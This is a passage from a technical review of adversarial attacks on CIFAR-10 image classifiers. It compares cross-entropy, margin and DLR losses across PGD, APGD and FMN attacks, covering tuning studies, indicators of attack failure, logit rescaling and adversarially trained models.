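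The study tested both CE and the margin loss with two families of optimisers, SGD and Adam, and four rules for changing the step size. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the average robust accuracy was between 64% and 68% with the margin loss and between 83% and 96% with CE. The margin loss found more adversarial examples than CE with every combination of optimiser and step-size rule, and the gap in average robust accuracy was always at least 16 points.

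The robust accuracies measured with CE are too high for inconsistency to be the cause, even though CE's deficit across eight different searches seems to strongly support the consistency explanation. On one WideResNet-70-16, six of the eight CE attacks left robust accuracy at 100%, meaning they found no adversarial examples. A follow-up study, *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024), ran APGD with CE on the same model and measured 74.1%. Adversarial examples could therefore be found with CE, but FMN's search had missed them. The first study also scored each combination on the images used for tuning, at most 100 per model.

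The follow-up study used a better tuning method, Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising settings from the results of earlier trials. It combined CE, the margin loss and DLR with four optimiser setups, giving 12 configurations per model, with 32 tuning trials for each. Mura and colleagues report the three configurations with the smallest median perturbation for each of 12 models.

CE reached the top three on two CIFAR-10 models that were also in the first study. The table compares CE's robust accuracies in the two studies, and the last column shows the best result with DLR in the follow-up.

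| Model | CE in first study | CE in follow-up | Best DLR in follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 76% to 94% | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% to 94% | 61.6% | 59.6% |

On these two models, most of CE's deficit disappeared after better tuning, as the optimisation explanation predicts. The remaining differences are 0.6 and 2.0 points on 1,000 test images. But the follow-up reports only the best configurations, so these are the models on which CE did unusually well. The two studies also differ in their test images and in details of FMN.

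DLR took 29 of the 36 places in the top three, the margin loss took 5 and CE took 2. If the losses had been equally good, each would have taken about 12. DLR's advantage over the margin loss can't come from consistency. Mura and colleagues attribute it to DLR's scale invariance, which they say makes the step size easier to tune. This explanation is doubtful for their own attack, which already removes the effect of scale by replacing each gradient with its sign before passing it to the optimiser. DLR's advantage was also small where both losses reached the top three on CIFAR-10, with median perturbations differing by less than a tenth of one pixel-value step.

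### Signs that a search has failed

A researcher can also examine individual attacks for signs of trouble. Pintor and colleagues define six indicators of attack failure. Four are useful for comparing losses on an ordinary classifier:

- **Unavailable gradients:** the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it.
- **Silent success:** the attack passed an adversarial point but returned one that is not adversarial.
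- **Incomplete optimisation:** the best loss found so far improved by at least 1% of its total range during the last ten steps.
- **Unconstrained attack failure:** the attack fails even without a limit on the size of the perturbation.

The remaining two concern randomised models and attacks computed on a substitute model.

Zero gradients and incomplete optimisation both indicate a problem with the search. More steps may fix incomplete optimisation, but not zero gradients. If neither appears and a cross-entropy attack still fails, the search may have reached a local maximum, or cross-entropy may be inconsistent with the 0-1 loss.

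Silent success is more informative if the researcher compares the loss at the adversarial point with the loss at the returned point. The margin loss must have fallen from above zero to zero or below, so the attack overshot. CE may have risen. If it did, CE ranks the two points wrongly, because it gives the correctly classified point a higher loss than the adversarial one.

If an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, that suggests a fault in the search, whichever of the two losses it uses. Without a limit, the attacker could turn the image into a real image of another class, which the classifier would usually recognise with a large margin. By the ln(K − 1) bound, an attack that maximised CE exactly would then succeed too. But passing this check doesn't prove that the search works inside a small ball. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PGD found an adversarial example for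 every image once the limit was removed, although it had missed many within the limit.

None of these indicators measures consistency directly. A researcher could test it by starting a CE attack at a known adversarial example and continuing to maximise the loss. If the attack ended at a correctly classified point with a higher CE, maximising CE would have moved the search away from an adversarial example it already had. On images where the ordinary CE attack fails but this one stays adversarial, the ordinary attack's starting point is more likely to be the problem than the loss.

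### Rescaling changes two things at once

Dividing a model's logits by a constant before computing CE does not test for rounding errors alone. It leaves every prediction unchanged and makes the gradients larger, but even in exact arithmetic it also changes the weights of the rival classes and can change which point has the highest CE.

Multiplying all logits by c makes every margin c times as large, so an exact CE attack can miss only if the best reachable margin on the original scale is at most ln(K − 1)/c. The lead at which 32-bit arithmetic loses the true-class entry of the gradient is also divided by c. The following values are for ten classes, and the last column assumes that one rival is far ahead of the others.

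| Factor c | Largest original margin at which exact CE can miss | Original lead at which rounding removes the true-class entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.97 | about 166 |
| 1 | 2.20 | about 16.6 |
| 10 | 0.22 | about 1.7 |

A larger c makes CE more consistent but more prone to rounding errors. For very large c, CE divided by c approaches the margin loss wherever the prediction is wrong, and its gradient concentrates on the incorrect class with the largest logit. For very small c, CE is almost linear in the logits and gives all incorrect classes nearly equal weight.

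When Croce and Hein divided the logits of Atzmon and colleagues' model by up to 1,000, the CE attack became much stronger. If anything, the division made CE less consistent with the 0-1 loss, so better consistency can't explain the improvement. The natural explanation is that the division reduced rounding and vanishing gradients, although it also changed how CE weights the classes' gradients, which may have helped the search.

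MIFPE enlarges the logits of the hypersphere model, and its large gain there could likewise come from better consistency with the 0-1 loss, a better search direction or both.

Researchers can separate the effects of rounding and the weights by changing one at a time. Running the same attack with the same logits in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic isolates rounding. Yu and Xu did this and found that rounding had little effect on the TRADES model. Changing c in 64-bit arithmetic, within a range where rounding stays negligible, isolates the effect of the weights. This second test still combines two effects, because the weights change both the location of CE's maximum and the path towards it.

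### Measuring R, R' and R'' exactly

The most direct test would compute all three risks on a network small enough for exact methods. The two-input linear classifier from the section on consistency is small enough to do this by hand. This example uses five clean points with b = 0 and a equal to −0.70, −0.55, −0.50, −0.45 and −0.30. The attacker can change each input by up to 0.3 and searches with a single sign step of that size.

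| Loss | R | R' | R'' |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 4/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Margin | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

Only the first point has no adversarial example in its ball. For the second and third points, the model correctly classifies CE's exact maximiser, and the search finds it every time. So all of CE's missed examples here count towards R − R'. In Gowal and colleagues' example where the leading rival changes, the margin attack's failure counts towards R' − R'' instead.

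The same measurement is possible in principle for small networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides an L∞ ball into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are linear in the input. A solver can maximise the margin of every rival class in each region, which gives R. CE is a convex function of the logits, so its maximum over each region is at a corner. Checking all the corners gives R', and running PGD gives R''.

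The number of regions and corners grows too quickly for this to work on the large CIFAR-10 models. Mura and colleagues also call exhaustive search and formal verification infeasible in practice for this kind of evaluation. A test on a small network could show how often the network correctly classifies CE's exact maximiser, but the result might not hold for larger models, which have more inputs and different margins.

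### Unequal computation

An attack can also look better because it computed more gradients. This weakens some comparisons of losses, such as the one between BETA, with one search per rival class, and a single PGD run.

It does not explain the main differences, though. Croce and Hein gave every loss the same number of iterations and restarts, and Xia and colleagues compared their losses with CE and the margin loss over 100 steps. Each of Xia and colleagues' searches for a loss used up to 50 million gradients, about 50 times as many as one full PGD-100 evaluation, but they applied the resulting formulas to the seven unseen models without searching again.

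Tuning also takes a long time in the FMN studies. On one batch of 128 images, Mura and colleagues measured about 263 seconds for tuning and 7.5 seconds for a single attack. The tuning favours FMN over APGD, which they ran without tuning, but it does not favour one loss over another because every loss had the same number of trials.

### Models trained against one attack loss

Adversarial training usually generates its examples with CE, so a model might learn to resist CE attacks in particular. Another loss might then seem stronger only because the model was not trained against it. If so, CE should do worst on models trained in the standard way, with PGD and CE.

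Croce and Hein's results suggest that adversarial training with CE does not make CE a weaker attack than the margin loss. They tested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the best-known product of this kind of training, using PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. Robust accuracy was 44.81% with CE and 45.77% with the margin loss, so CE was the stronger attack even though the model had been trained to resist it. The margin loss had its largest advantage on a model by Pang and colleagues that had no adversarial training.

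Liu and colleagues' ResNet-34 results agree. They used ten-step PGD to generate the training examples for all four training methods. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | PGD | Carlini and Wagner attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | −0.27 |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 5.23 |
| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 3.72 |
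| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 4.18 |

Familiarity with PGD can't by itself explain why CE falls behind on three of these models and not on the fourth. The training methods also differ in what they train the network to learn from adversarial examples, which may affect the size of its margins. If the methods used for the three models where CE falls behind keep the reachable margins smaller, CE's inconsistency would matter more on those models. A researcher could check this by measuring the largest margins that strong attacks reach on each of the four models.

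Specialisation could still explain the lead of the automatically found losses, since none of the models were trained against them. To test this, a researcher could train a network on adversarial examples generated with BS5 and then attack it with both BS5 and the margin loss. If BS5 leads because the models are unfamiliar with it, that lead should disappear on the new network.
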